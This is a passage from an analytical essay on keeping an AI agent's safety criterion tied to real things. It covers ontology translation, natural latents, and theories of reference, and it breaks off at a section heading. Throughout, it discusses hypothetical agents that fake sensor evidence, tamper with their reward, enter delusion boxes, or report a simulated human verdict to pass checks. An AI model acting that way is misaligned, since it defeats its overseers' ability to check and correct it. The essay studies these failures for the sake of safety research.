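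De Blanc wants φ to depend only on how the two models are built, not on what anyone calls their states. The procedure therefore also constructs a mapping ψ in the other direction, and adjusts φ and ψ until each model can stand in for the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, for example, it should be possible to translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The two models should also predict the same observations. The procedure measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(P‖Q), which is zero when the probabilities in Q equal those in P and grows as Q becomes a worse approximation. It then minimizes the sum

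Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ ψT<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup>φ) + D(A<sub>1</sub> ‖ A<sub>0</sub>φ) + Σ<sub>x</sub> D(T<sub>0</sub><sup>x</sup> ‖ φT<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup>ψ) + D(A<sub>0</sub> ‖ A<sub>1</sub>ψ).

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays where it is if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A simple search from random starting values found several different solutions, and the best of ten runs gave this mapping:

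| New square | Old square or squares | New utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. The result would be less obvious if the goal had been old square 3, next to the right end. New square 4 would then be worth 1 and the middle square 0.496, so the agent would count standing in the middle as about half a success. Nothing in the original goal supports that figure, which comes entirely from how the two models fit together. Translation also loses some information, since translating old square 2 into the new model and back gives square 2 with a probability of only 0.851.

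### Which inputs come from the agent

The designers supply O<sub>0</sub> and U, and the agent's sensors and motors determine the possible observations and actions. The agent supplies T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> and A<sub>1</sub>, and judges that the new model is better than the old one. Because φ depends on T<sub>1</sub><sup>x</sup> and A<sub>1</sub>, anything that changes how the agent models the world can also change what it values, and a safety criterion that used φ would contain a term the agent controls.

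De Blanc's suggestion for practical use would largely prevent this. The programmers would specify a family of possible ontologies and translate the utility function into each of them before switching the agent on. What the agent learns would then affect which ontology it believes, but not how the utility function translates into it. However, the agent could only use ontologies that its programmers had described in advance.

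Even an accurate new model can produce a bad translation. De Blanc does not discuss faked evidence, but the procedure can be applied to it in a small version of the vault. Suppose the old model has two states, "safe", in which the camera always shows the diamond, and "gone", in which it always shows an empty pedestal. The agent then learns of a third possible state, "faked", in which the diamond is gone but the camera still shows one. If φ maps "faked" to "gone", the old model predicts an empty pedestal where the new model predicts a diamond, and the mismatch is infinite. If φ maps "faked" to "safe", the predictions match perfectly. The procedure therefore chooses "safe", and the agent gets full utility when the diamond is stolen, even though its new model represents the theft correctly.

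Allowing for camera faults in the old model doesn't help much. If the old model gives the camera a 1% chance of showing a diamond when the diamond is gone, mapping "faked" to "gone" adds about 6.6 bits of mismatch instead of an infinite amount, but mapping it to "safe" still gives a smaller mismatch. The right mapping can give the smaller mismatch only if both models include some action, such as weighing the pedestal, whose result depends on whether the diamond is really there.

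### Objections to the procedure

De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. It does not cover models with continuous states, models that divide time into different steps, or agents whose sensors have been replaced.

Even a good match between states may not give the utility function that the designers would want. Suppose an agent values being far to the right on a line of ten positions, then finds that each position is made up of ten smaller ones. If φ assigns every small position to the large one that contains it, the new utility is flat across each block of ten and then jumps. The agent would have no reason to move within a block, although its designers would probably want it to value each small step. A mapping that spreads states over their neighbors, as φ does with the middle of the corridor, can smooth out the jumps. But many utility functions have the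 right average over each block, and the two models don't determine which is best. The designers would have to state a preference, for instance that similar states should have similar utilities.

A similar difficulty arises when an agent discovers something its designers had never heard of. If they made it cautious about risking money and it later finds a new kind of resource, mapping its new ontology back to the old one cannot determine how cautious it should be about risking that resource.

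We may also not need to build φ from scratch. The evidence that persuades someone to adopt a new theory often shows how the theory relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, came with rules for combining velocities that agree closely with the old rules at low speeds. This is a reasonable point about scientists, but when an agent's own discoveries supply the mapping, a safety criterion depends even more on the agent.

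A small translation error can be more dangerous than a large one. A translation that turns the criterion into nonsense will probably make every plan fail or let obviously absurd plans pass, and the developers will notice. One that is right in almost every case will look fine in testing. It is therefore better for a procedure to report that it found no match than to return the closest one available. Hibbard's matching of specifications involved the same choice.

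### The pointers problem

De Blanc's agent translates between two of its own models, while the AI in John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* has to translate from a human's model to its own. People's values mostly concern things such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, which are latent variables in their world models. People care about the true values of these variables, not just their own estimates. For example, someone who wants a friend to be happy doesn't merely want the friend to look happy.

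A person's values are about variables in that person's world model, which may match nothing in the AI's model or in the world. Wentworth gives the example of a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If the AI adopts the person's model, it also adopts that model's mistakes and may predict badly, but if it uses its own, better model, the person's values may have nothing to apply to.

Asking the person doesn't remove the difficulty. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in an obscure country. If the pictures don't show it, the person will rank that world too high. If they include news photographs of mass graves, the person will rank it low, but the AI may conclude only that killings should stay out of the news.

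Observing people's behavior is also not enough to identify their utility function, because for any utility function over latent variables, another over observations and actions leads to exactly the same choices. Suppose the diamond is in the vault with probability 0.98 when an untouched camera shows it, and 0.02 when a tampered camera does. An owner who values the diamond at 1 then behaves just like one who values an image from an untouched camera at 0.98 and an image from a tampered one at 0.02. Their choices could start to differ if their world model changed, but by then a designer already needs to know which utility function to carry over.

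Language models understand what people mean by "diamond" or "happy", at least well enough for everyday requests. This is good evidence that a modern AI has internal variables close to many human concepts. But the designer still has to tie the criterion to the right variable, because an AI with a variable for the diamond also has variables for what the camera shows and what the owner believes.

Another reply is that no general method of matching models should be the final basis for the decision. If people have built their moral rules around pleasing their ancestors' spirits and then learn that there are no spirits, they might drop the rules or keep them as a way of honoring the dead. The right choice depends on what those people would endorse on reflection, which comparing the models' structure cannot reveal. This is a reason not to use a procedure like de Blanc's alone, but the AI would still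 need to know which human concept to revise.

### Natural latents

Some concepts may be easier to carry over than others. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for the conditions under which a translation must exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who have each learned a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observables, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub>, which could be readings from two places or two periods. Alice explains the observables with a latent variable Λ<sub>A</sub>, and Bob with Λ<sub>B</sub>. The results use three conditions:

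- Agreement on observables means that both models give X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> the same joint probabilities. The agents may disagree about everything else.
- Mediation means that a latent explains everything the observables have in common. Once its value is fixed, X<sub>1</sub> carries no further information about X<sub>2</sub>: P(X<sub>1</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> | Λ) = P(X<sub>1</sub> | Λ) · P(X<sub>2</sub> | Λ).
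- Redundancy means that either observable alone is enough to work out the latent: Λ = f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>) for some functions f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub>.

A latent is natural if it satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Let X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> be the detailed states of two chunks of the gas some distance apart, each containing a great many molecules. Measuring either chunk gives a very precise estimate of the temperature, so temperature satisfies redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the exact motions in one chunk provide almost no information about those in the other, so temperature also satisfies mediation.

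Whether a concept is natural can depend on the choice of observables. The bias of a die mediates between 1,000 separate rolls, but a single roll gives very little information about the bias. If X<sub>1</sub> is the first 500 rolls and X<sub>2</sub> is the other 500, either batch gives a good estimate of the bias, so the bias is approximately natural.

### Two theorems about translation

By Theorem 1, if one latent, Λ, mediates between the observables, and another, Λ′, is redundant across them, then Λ′ is a function of Λ.

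The proof is short when the conditions hold exactly. Once the value of Λ is fixed, X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> are independent by mediation, and so are f<sub>1</sub>(X<sub>1</sub>) and f<sub>2</sub>(X<sub>2</sub>). By redundancy, both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. If Λ′ could still be 0 or 1 with equal probability, for example, the two calculations would disagree half the time. Λ′ must therefore have a single value for each value of Λ.

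Theorem 2 applies this to translation. Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and both of their latents mediate. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent is natural.

Half of the theorem follows from Theorem 1, because Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. For the other half, Bob could use X<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent. X<sub>1</sub> mediates because once its value is fixed, nothing about X<sub>1</sub> remains to be learned. Alice's latent must then be a function of X<sub>1</sub> alone. Bob could also have chosen X<sub>2</sub>, so her latent must also be a function of X<sub>2</sub> alone, and this is the redundancy condition. The assumption that Alice's latent mediates is necessary because otherwise she could satisfy the guarantee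 with a constant, which is a function of anything.

If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other. This narrows the choice of mapping much more than matching structure alone does. The agent may store temperature under unfamiliar labels, but a person who calculates it from X<sub>1</sub> can see which internal value corresponds to each temperature.

### Approximate versions

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions. They measure the error in bits. H(Λ′ | Λ) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows Λ, and it is zero when Λ settles the matter. Let ε<sub>med</sub> be the error in the mediation condition and ε<sub>red</sub> the error in the redundancy condition. For two observables,

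H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>.

The worked example is a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and notes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates exactly and ε<sub>med</sub> = 0. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch almost always has the same median. Given the second batch, the remaining uncertainty about the first median is about 0.058 bits.

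A rough calculation gives nearly the same figure. The second batch leaves substantial doubt only when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, which covers about 6% of the possible values. In those cases the uncertainty is close to 1 bit, so the average is about 0.06 bits. By the theorem, the bias then determines Carol's median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. Since the first batch determines its own median exactly, only one of the two redundancy errors is nonzero, which tightens the bound to 0.058 bits.

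Two posts from 2026 examine how close to natural a latent can be. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* describes a case in which Alice and Bob both observe the same fair bit, except that 1% of the time Bob receives an unrelated random bit instead. Their observations still share 0.955 bits of mutual information. But there is no longer any varying quantity that Alice and Bob can each determine with certainty from their own observation, so there is no exact natural latent.

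*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates the smallest possible errors for two quantities that follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If a latent explains their connection except for a leftover correlation r, then the observer who knows less about the latent must lack at least

½ log<sub>2</sub>[(1 + ρ)/(1 + r)]

bits of information about it that the other could supply. With ρ = 0.8 and a latent that explains everything (r = 0), that shortfall is at least about 0.42 bits. The best compromise has errors of about 0.16 bits in both conditions. Surprisingly, the minimum gets larger as the two views become more alike, and it falls to zero only when they are identical.

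Theorem 2 also requires that the observables determine the latent almost completely, which they don't do for many graded concepts. For example, a batch of flips never reveals a coin's exact bias. *$500 Bounty Problem* asks whether a sharper natural latent always exists in such cases. For the coin, that latent could be the first binary digit of the bias, which shows only whether the bias is above one half. A proof published in 2025 contained an invalid step that could not be repaired, according to a note added to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. *Redux* gave a new proof in August 2026. The result concerns whether a sharp latent exists, and that latent may not be the concept people had in mind.

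### Who checks the conditions

Wentworth and Lorell do not propose a safety check, so what follows is an inference from their theorems. Suppose Alice is the human who writes the criterion and Bob is the agent. If Alice's concept is natural in her model, then any model of Bob's that predicts the same observables and has a latent that mediates between them must determine the concept. For this direction, Theorem 1 requires only that Alice's concept be redundant. A designer can therefore use a concept like Carol's median, which can be estimated almost perfectly from either batch but leaves much of what the batches share unexplained. The lower limits for normally distributed quantities are then less of an obstacle, because they apply to latents that also mediate.

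| Condition | What it concerns | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy of the human's concept | The concept and the observables | Two groups of people work out the concept, each from one observable, and compare answers |
| Agreement on observables | The forecasts of both models | A tester compares the agent's forecasts with people's forecasts and with events |
| Mediation by the agent's latent | The inside of the agent's model | Developers intervene on internal states |

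People can check redundancy without involving the agent. If one group sees only the readings from the vault's scale and another sees only its door records, the two groups should nearly always agree on whether the diamond is there.

A tester can check from outside whether the agent's predictions agree with people's, as long as the agent has no reason to give false forecasts. But developers want a capable agent because it predicts some things better than people do, and on those things the predictions will not agree. The theorems do not require agreement on everything, so the designer can choose observables that people already predict well, but the guarantee then covers only concepts that those observables reveal.

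Approximate agreement between two agents' predictions is not enough to guarantee that a concept carries over from one to the other. Wentworth and Lorell's *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2<sup>−50</sup>. By the usual measure, their predictions are only about 50 bits apart, yet the first agent's natural latent contains the whole million-bit message and the second's is empty. Both latents satisfy the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit.

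This is a problem for a safety criterion because an agent and its developers may seem to agree in every test and then come to use very different concepts after a single unusual observation. Whether it is a defect in general is debatable. A short report of a decisive experiment can rightly change how scientists think about an entire field, so perhaps a small amount of evidence should sometimes change an agent's concepts too.

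Mediation is the condition that depends on the agent's internals. The observables only have to be independent, given the latent, under the probabilities in the agent's own model. If developers ask the agent which latent it uses and accept its answer, they are relying on a term the agent controls.

Developers can do better without knowing what the internal states mean. Let X<sub>1</sub> be the observations so far and X<sub>2</sub> the future ones. If all of the agent's forecasts pass through its belief state, that state mediates between X<sub>1</sub> and X<sub>2</sub> in the agent's model. To test this, developers can copy a belief state into a run with a different history, keep the agent's rule for choosing actions the same, and check whether the forecasts depend only on the copied state. If they do, the belief state must determine any fact that people could work out from X<sub>1</sub> alone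 and also from X<sub>2</sub> alone, such as whether someone has welded the vault's door shut. The test has to cover every route from past observations to the forecasts, including any stored memory the agent can consult.

### What the theorems do not guarantee

Determining a concept is a weak requirement. X<sub>1</sub> is always a valid mediator, so an agent that only stored the raw video would satisfy the theorem. The video determines whether the door is welded shut, but someone still has to write a program that recognizes a welded door. The theorem establishes that a function from the agent's latent to the human's concept exists, but not that it is simple or that anyone could find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

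They do give reasons to expect something better than raw video. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the observables share, so a system with limited capacity that has to predict one observable from another will often tend to represent it. They also point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be very hard if babies didn't already divide the world in much the same way as adults. These reasons are plausible, but they are not part of the proof.

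The agent also does not have to use the concept when it plans. Its belief state may determine whether the diamond is in the vault while its plans aim only at a good camera image. It does not have to report the concept either, because even when its belief state contains the truth, the reporter attached to it can simulate a human viewer instead.

The approximate bounds are averages, which makes them less useful for rare disasters. If a yes-or-no concept has 0.12 bits of remaining uncertainty, even the best possible translation could be wrong up to 6% of the time. Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000, like the limit in the RobotCorp example, would require a bound of about 0.0002 bits. And if thefts happen on 1 day in 10,000, the total uncertainty about whether one happens today is only about 0.0015 bits, so a latent with no information about thefts would meet a bound of that size.

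The average also depends on the probability the models assign to each situation. A search over plans may choose one that leads to a situation to which both models gave almost no probability, and the translation could be wrong every time there.

Finally, redundancy makes the human's concept depend on the chosen observables. If a thief fools the camera but not the scale, their readings conflict, and people can see that something is wrong. If the thief fools both, the concept derived from either one is "safe". The agent's latent must then determine that verdict, whether or not the real diamond is still in the vault.

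## Fixing what a term refers to from outside the agent

If a thief steals a diamond from a vault and fools every sensor, any concept derived from the sensor readings will give the wrong answer about whether the diamond is there. The word "diamond" will still refer to the stolen stone, so an owner who says "my diamond is safe" will be wrong, even if nobody ever finds out. A designer would like the terms of a safety criterion to keep referring to the same things even when the sensors are fooled.

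In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that a word refers through its history, so a speaker can use it to refer to a thing they describe badly or not at all. On one traditional view, a word instead refers to whatever fits the description the speaker associates with it.

### Reference through a chain of speakers

In Kripke's theory of reference, as Cappelen and Dever explain it in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), someone first attaches a name to a thing, for example by pointing at it. Other people learn the name and pass it on, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Anyone in this chain who uses the name refers to the original thing. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist can still refer to him, although that description fits many people. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark starts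 a new chain.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, show how little a speaker's beliefs need to contribute to what a word refers to. In their example, Luke, a logic student, has read one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the sentence, he is wrong, because he is talking about Peano. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits Luke's belief, it would refer to Gödel, and Luke would be right.

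Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, whose lakes contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical makeup, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about what they called "water". The word would still have referred to H<sub>2</sub>O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been in contact with. Putnam also noted that speakers rely on experts. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech is still wrong to call an elm a beech, because "beech" refers to the trees that experts call beeches.

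### The "just more theory" objection

Putnam's "just more theory" objection applies to the causal theory as well, since someone can reinterpret the words that state it.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) argues that something other than theory must limit what words can refer to. A detective can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders because the older words in that description already refer to things. A whole language can't get its reference this way all at once, because there would be no older words to rely on. If the only rule is that words refer to whatever makes the speakers' total theory true, Newman's objection applies and almost any theory comes out true.

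In Chalmers's terms, Lewis replies that a causal constraint is external. Words must actually stand in the causal relation to the things they refer to, however anyone interprets the statement of that constraint, just as a low bridge stops a tall truck however the driver interprets the sign on it.

A theory of reference can be true even if its defender can never win the argument with a skeptic. Lewis concedes that the skeptic can always keep the debate going by asking what the words of each new answer refer to.

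Lewis also warns causal theorists not to replace a real causal constraint with a description in causal terms, because the description would only be more theory.

### Natural referents

Lewis preferred a constraint based on the things themselves. The members of some classes, such as the class of silver objects, share a real similarity. An object made up of the coffee in one cup, the ink in one sentence, a nearby sparrow and a left shoe is a very poor candidate for the meaning of an ordinary word.

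This naturalness comes in degrees. For Lewis, the most natural properties are those physicists discover, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer the chain of definitions that connects them to these. The chain for cats is long, but it would be far longer for a random assortment of objects. The correct interpretation of a language best balances giving its words natural referents against making its speakers' beliefs true. Lewis admits that how to weigh these two aims is vague.

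The philosopher Shamik Dasgupta has renewed Putnam's objection. Suppose someone picks out a rival set of properties that are to the natural ones as "grue" is to "green". "Grue" applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things otherwise. Theories stated in these rival terms would have their own kind of merit, and Dasgupta asks what makes the usual kind objectively better. One reply is that facts stated in our terms can be objective even if rival terms exist. Philosophers also disagree about how much naturalness mattered to Lewis's own theory of meaning.

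Even if Lewis is right, naturalness helps a safety criterion only to a limited extent. It rules out far-fetched readings of "the diamond is in the vault", such as one that refers to the diamond until 2030 and to a photograph of it afterwards. It does much less to rule out the reading "the camera shows a diamond", which is also a fairly natural condition. Lewis acknowledges a similar difficulty with rabbits, since the attached parts of a rabbit are hardly less natural than the whole animal.

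### Adding text and adding a measurement

Suppose a designer rewrites the vault criterion to require "the real diamond, not a copy or a picture of it". Whatever checks the criterion still has to interpret "real" and "copy". If the agent's world model does this, and its variable for the diamond tracks the camera image instead of the diamond, the new wording may change nothing.

A second designer puts a scale under the pedestal, connects it to a separate computer, and makes the criterion fail if the weight changes. The scale's reading doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the criterion's text. This constrains the agent, but only on weight, so replacing the object with a rock of the same weight would pass. The constraint also holds only while the agent can't alter the scale, the connection or the computer.

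Measurements can also help find the right variable inside the agent. Suppose testers flip a coin every day to decide whether the diamond stays in the vault, and developers look for an internal yes-or-no variable that matches. A variable that has nothing to do with the diamond has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching for ten days in a row. Among a million such variables, about 977 would match by luck. After 30 days, the expected number falls to about 0.001.

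Repeating the same test for more days would never eliminate a variable that tracks the camera image, because the image changes whenever the diamond moves. Only tests in which one changes without the other can eliminate it. More tests of the same kind help rule out variables that match the right one by coincidence, but varied tests are needed to rule out those that normally change with it.

### Goals about the environment

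In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) ask how to build a system that robustly pursues goals about its environment instead of its sense data. The agent that earns a reward when a person sees an apricot on a plate faces the same difficulty. In the paper's example, the goal is to put food in a room, and the evidence comes from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button on seeing food. An object that looks like a sandwich and weighs the same could fool all three. Taylor and colleagues doubt that adding harder-to-fool sensors would work for highly capable systems.

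They suggest defining the goal by example. People put a sandwich in the room, and the developers record G, the state that the system's world model assigns to the world at that moment. This resembles Kripke's naming by pointing. A function φ then compresses each state s into a short list of numbers, and the utility is

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖².

Utility is highest when the compressed state matches the compressed example. The system chooses φ so that these numbers predict future observations well.

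Suppose that in state A the room contains a sandwich. In state B, a printed picture is in front of the camera, a rock is on the scale, and the system has tricked the person into pressing the button. The two states look the same at first, but moving the camera would reveal the picture. A φ that predicts future observations well should therefore separate them, and B should get a lower utility.

State C is harder to distinguish from A. The system has plugged its inputs into a delusion box, which will show it a room with a sandwich whatever it does next. C and A predict the same future observations, so φ may treat them as the same.

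Taylor and colleagues propose to limit how fast φ can change. Just before the system enters the box, it could still leave and find no sandwich, so φ should place that moment far from G. Suppose the distance is 10 and φ can move by at most 1 per step. When the system enters the box one step later, φ still places it at least 9 from G, so its utility is at most −81.

This may only delay the problem, since φ could reach G after nine more steps in the box. The limit could also penalize real success. A person can put a sandwich on a table in one step, but φ might need ten steps to register it. Taylor and colleagues say the idea is worth exploring but still needs formal work and experiments.

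Another approach is to train the apricot agent not to interfere with its reward. Developers would repeatedly give the agent new abilities, each offering an easier way to get the reward without producing an apricot. At first, they would use an extra signal to tell the agent when it had faked success. They would then switch the signal off, keep adding abilities, and see whether the agent still ignored the shortcuts while getting better at producing real apricots. If it did, it might have learned to care about apricots, or only to avoid tampering with its reward. Developers could have someone else tamper with the reward button to help distinguish these two possibilities.

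### What labeled examples leave open

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Abram Demski compares three ways to teach an environmental goal, using the example of building a bridge. Each resembles a type of agent.

The first approach is ordinary supervised learning, in which a classifier learns from labeled observations to recognize a successful bridge. An agent that plans to satisfy the classifier has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. Developers can label such tricks as failures, but they would have to anticipate every trick, while the agent keeps learning and the classifier stays fixed. Demski compares this to punishing a reinforcement-learning agent each time it interferes with its reward.

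In the second approach, which Demski calls model-utility learning, the agent learns a world model only to predict well, and a separate classifier learns the goal from states of that model. Such an agent resembles one that judges its plans with its current utility function instead of predicting what reward it will get. It may reject a new trick for the right reason, that the plan doesn't produce a bridge. If the world model changes, developers can refit the classifier on the original examples.

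But the world model can also represent how people made the training set. "Bridge-building" could then mean the physical situations that people recorded and labeled as bridge-building for this system. This reading always matches the labels at least as well as the intended one. More labels can't rule it out, because it already excludes any example that people label as a failure.

The same applies to the vault, as these staged cases show:

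| Case | Label | Is the diamond there? | Does the camera show it? | Does the record list it as there? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place | Pass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond removed openly | Fail | No | No | No |
| Diamond in place, camera covered | Pass | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diamond swapped for a copy | Fail | No | Yes | No |
| Diamond stolen in use, record altered | None | No | No | Yes |

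The third and fourth cases rule out the reading based on the camera. The labeled cases can't distinguish the diamond from the record, because the labels come from the record. The two remaining readings give different answers in the last case, which has no label. A human simulator is slightly different from the reading based on the record, because it predicts what a person would conclude even where no record exists.

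In Demski's third approach, people judge the agent's candidate interpretations of the goal. They could classify imaginary cases, such as a bridge in a world with no people to label it. If they said it was a bridge, that would count against the interpretation based on the record. This approach resembles having an agent seek human approval for each action. It might work, but someone would first have to explain the agent's interpretations in terms people understand, and that explanation could be wrong.

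### When nobody is there to judge

Labels and approval can correct an agent only while someone provides them. An agent might model everything as quantum fields, with no variable for people, and learn to predict an overseer's verdicts. During training, each real verdict corrects its prediction. Once the agent is in use and nobody gives verdicts, its answer to "Would the overseer approve?" depends on what it learned to compute. That could be the overseer's judgment, the sound waves in one part of the office, or the contents of the memory chip that stored the labels, because all three indicated the same verdicts while the overseer was in the office.

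This case is deliberately extreme. An agent that has learned to predict many people in many places would probably need something closer to a model of those people than a model of one room. Varied training data therefore give some protection, but they don't show which reading the agent will use in situations unlike those it was trained on.

Developers could instead make sure that someone is always present. This is reasonable for rare, important decisions but expensive for frequent ones. If reviewing a plan takes five minutes, one person can review 96 plans in an eight-hour day, and an agent that makes 10,000 plans a day would need 105 reviewers. Checking a random 1% of plans needs only two people but misses any particular plan 99% of the time. Reviewers can also be fooled, so the criterion would still depend on a person's judgment instead of on the diamond.

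A measuring instrument can keep working after the overseer leaves. For example, a sealed recorder under the pedestal could log the weight every minute for someone to read once a month. The owner might learn about a theft a month late, but the agent would have been under an outside check the whole time. This delay is acceptable for testing an agent but not for stopping a plan that can't be undone.

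### Whether a language model's words refer

Language models are trained on words with long histories of use. If a model inherits what those words refer to, "diamond" in its answers would refer to diamonds without further work by the designer.

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model's words could refer to things in the world. In their example, a speaker named Luke can refer to Peano without any contact with him or any true beliefs about his work. If ants happened to leave tracks spelling out Luke's sentence about Peano, the tracks would not refer to Peano, because nothing connects them to him. A language model has never met Peano either, but its training text goes back to people who used his name. Its lack of contact with Peano, or of true beliefs about his work, therefore doesn't show that its words fail to refer. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model belongs to a community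 of speakers in the right way, and whether it needs some minimal intention to use words as that community does.

Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, replies that history alone can't determine reference. It can explain why "water" refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and not XYZ, which people on Earth never encountered, but not why it refers to H<sub>2</sub>O and not oxygen, since every encounter with H<sub>2</sub>O is also an encounter with oxygen. Relying on chemists doesn't settle this, because even they use "water" differently in different experiments. Ostertag adds that in Kripke's theory each speaker must intend to preserve a word's reference, and he doubts that language models have such intentions. He accepts that their words could refer if the models did have them, or if reference turned out not to require this kind of deference to other speakers.

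Ostertag's objection also applies to criteria defined by example. Whenever people showed the agent a diamond during training, they also showed it carbon, a sparkling object and an image of a diamond, so pointing at the diamond doesn't determine which of these the agent should track. Staged tests can separate some of these where training did not, for instance by showing the agent a lump of graphite, which is carbon but not diamond.

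In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, Søgaard (2025) sorts the debate into five positions. Some researchers hold that language models have no semantics at all, and others that they capture only how words relate to each other. Among those who think the words refer, some attribute this to the models' internal structure and others to the chain of human use. A fifth group holds that the words refer only in chatbots trained on human feedback.

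Søgaard argues that internal structure and outside history both help determine what a term refers to. Color words may get their reference mainly from the model's internal map of colors, while names get theirs from the chain of use. As evidence for the role of internal structure, he cites work that matched words across languages without a dictionary, by comparing how models arrange them. But such a match connects one representation to another, which Søgaard calls weak reference, and Newman's objection shows that a match in structure alone establishes little about the world.

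Søgaard argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model already so good that training on feedback changes nothing. On that view, the model that had gone through the training would refer and the one that hadn't would not, even though the two are identical. Whether or not this is absurd as a theory of meaning, the difference couldn't matter for safety, because both models would behave the same way in the same situations.

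### Content that depends on training

Cappelen and Dever think Kripke's and Putnam's theories are too closely based on human life to apply directly to AI. They look for more general versions, using the example of SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that rates loan applicants. SmartCredit never points at or intends to refer to anything. They propose that its output means "high risk" because developers trained it on cases that people had labeled high or low risk and scored it on how well it matched the labels.

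Several details then affect what the output means. Suppose a programmer mislabels three reliable borrowers as high risk. The output might still mean "high risk", because the programmer intended that meaning, or it might mean "high risk or one of these three people", because that description fits every case labeled high risk.

Training with a logarithmic scoring rule instead of the Brier score could also lead the network to track a different property, because the logarithmic rule penalizes extreme errors more heavily. Suppose SmartCredit lowers its estimate of the chance that a high-risk applicant is high risk from 1% to 0.1%. The penalty rises from about 1.96 to 2.00 under the Brier score, which squares the errors, but from 2 to 3 under the logarithmic rule.

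When several meanings are possible, Cappelen and Dever favor the theory that gives the people interpreting the system the most knowledge. This is sensible for someone who wants to learn from the output, but less suitable for a safety criterion, because the reading that is most informative to people may not be the one that guides the agent's plans. The most informative reading can also change with the people and cases the system encounters, even if the network stays the same.

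Cappelen and Dever also consider the view that SmartCredit's output has no meaning and is only evidence. Their main objection uses the example of a network that seems to detect stop signs but may respond to some complicated property of the images that merely accompanied stop signs in training. Small changes to an image can separate that property from the stop signs. They suspect that a full account of when such evidence is reliable would come close to a theory of meaning. A designer needs to establish that the output is reliable either way, because even an output that means "stop sign" is dangerous if it is often wrong.

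### What inherited reference would add to a criterion

If an agent's words inherit their reference from their history of use, its statement "the diamond is safe" is about the real diamond and is false after a theft. The agent can't change this by encoding its beliefs differently, because that history is outside the agent and mostly in the past. A developer who knows the diamond is gone can therefore count the statement as false, whatever internal state produced it.

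Inherited reference doesn't make the statement true, just as it doesn't make Luke right about Peano. It also doesn't show that the agent can recognize a diamond. A speaker who can't tell elms from beeches can still refer to both, and an agent could likewise refer to diamonds while mistaking good copies for them.

The benefit also applies mainly to statements. A latent variable in the agent's world model has no chain of use from which to inherit a referent, because people have not passed it from one to another as they do words. Cappelen and Dever's proposal about training might give such variables content, but they focus on outputs and leave internal states for later work.

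An agent could gain some control even over public words if their reference depends on experts. If "diamond" refers to what experts call diamonds, and AI systems become the experts, those systems will help determine what the word refers to. Cappelen and Dever regard this as a fairly small step from Putnam's view. A designer can guard against such control by specifying which people or instruments will settle doubtful cases and keeping them independent of the agent. If a laboratory uses the agent to tell diamonds from copies, the laboratory's certificate is not an independent check.

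## Checking plans against a world model the agent did not supply

A designer who cannot rely on an agent's own model of the vault can use a separate model to predict what the agent's plan would do, then apply the safety criterion to that prediction. The agent can then no longer pass by changing its beliefs or how it encodes them. The verdict depends instead on how accurate the separate model is and whether the agent can influence it.

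### World model, safety specification and verifier

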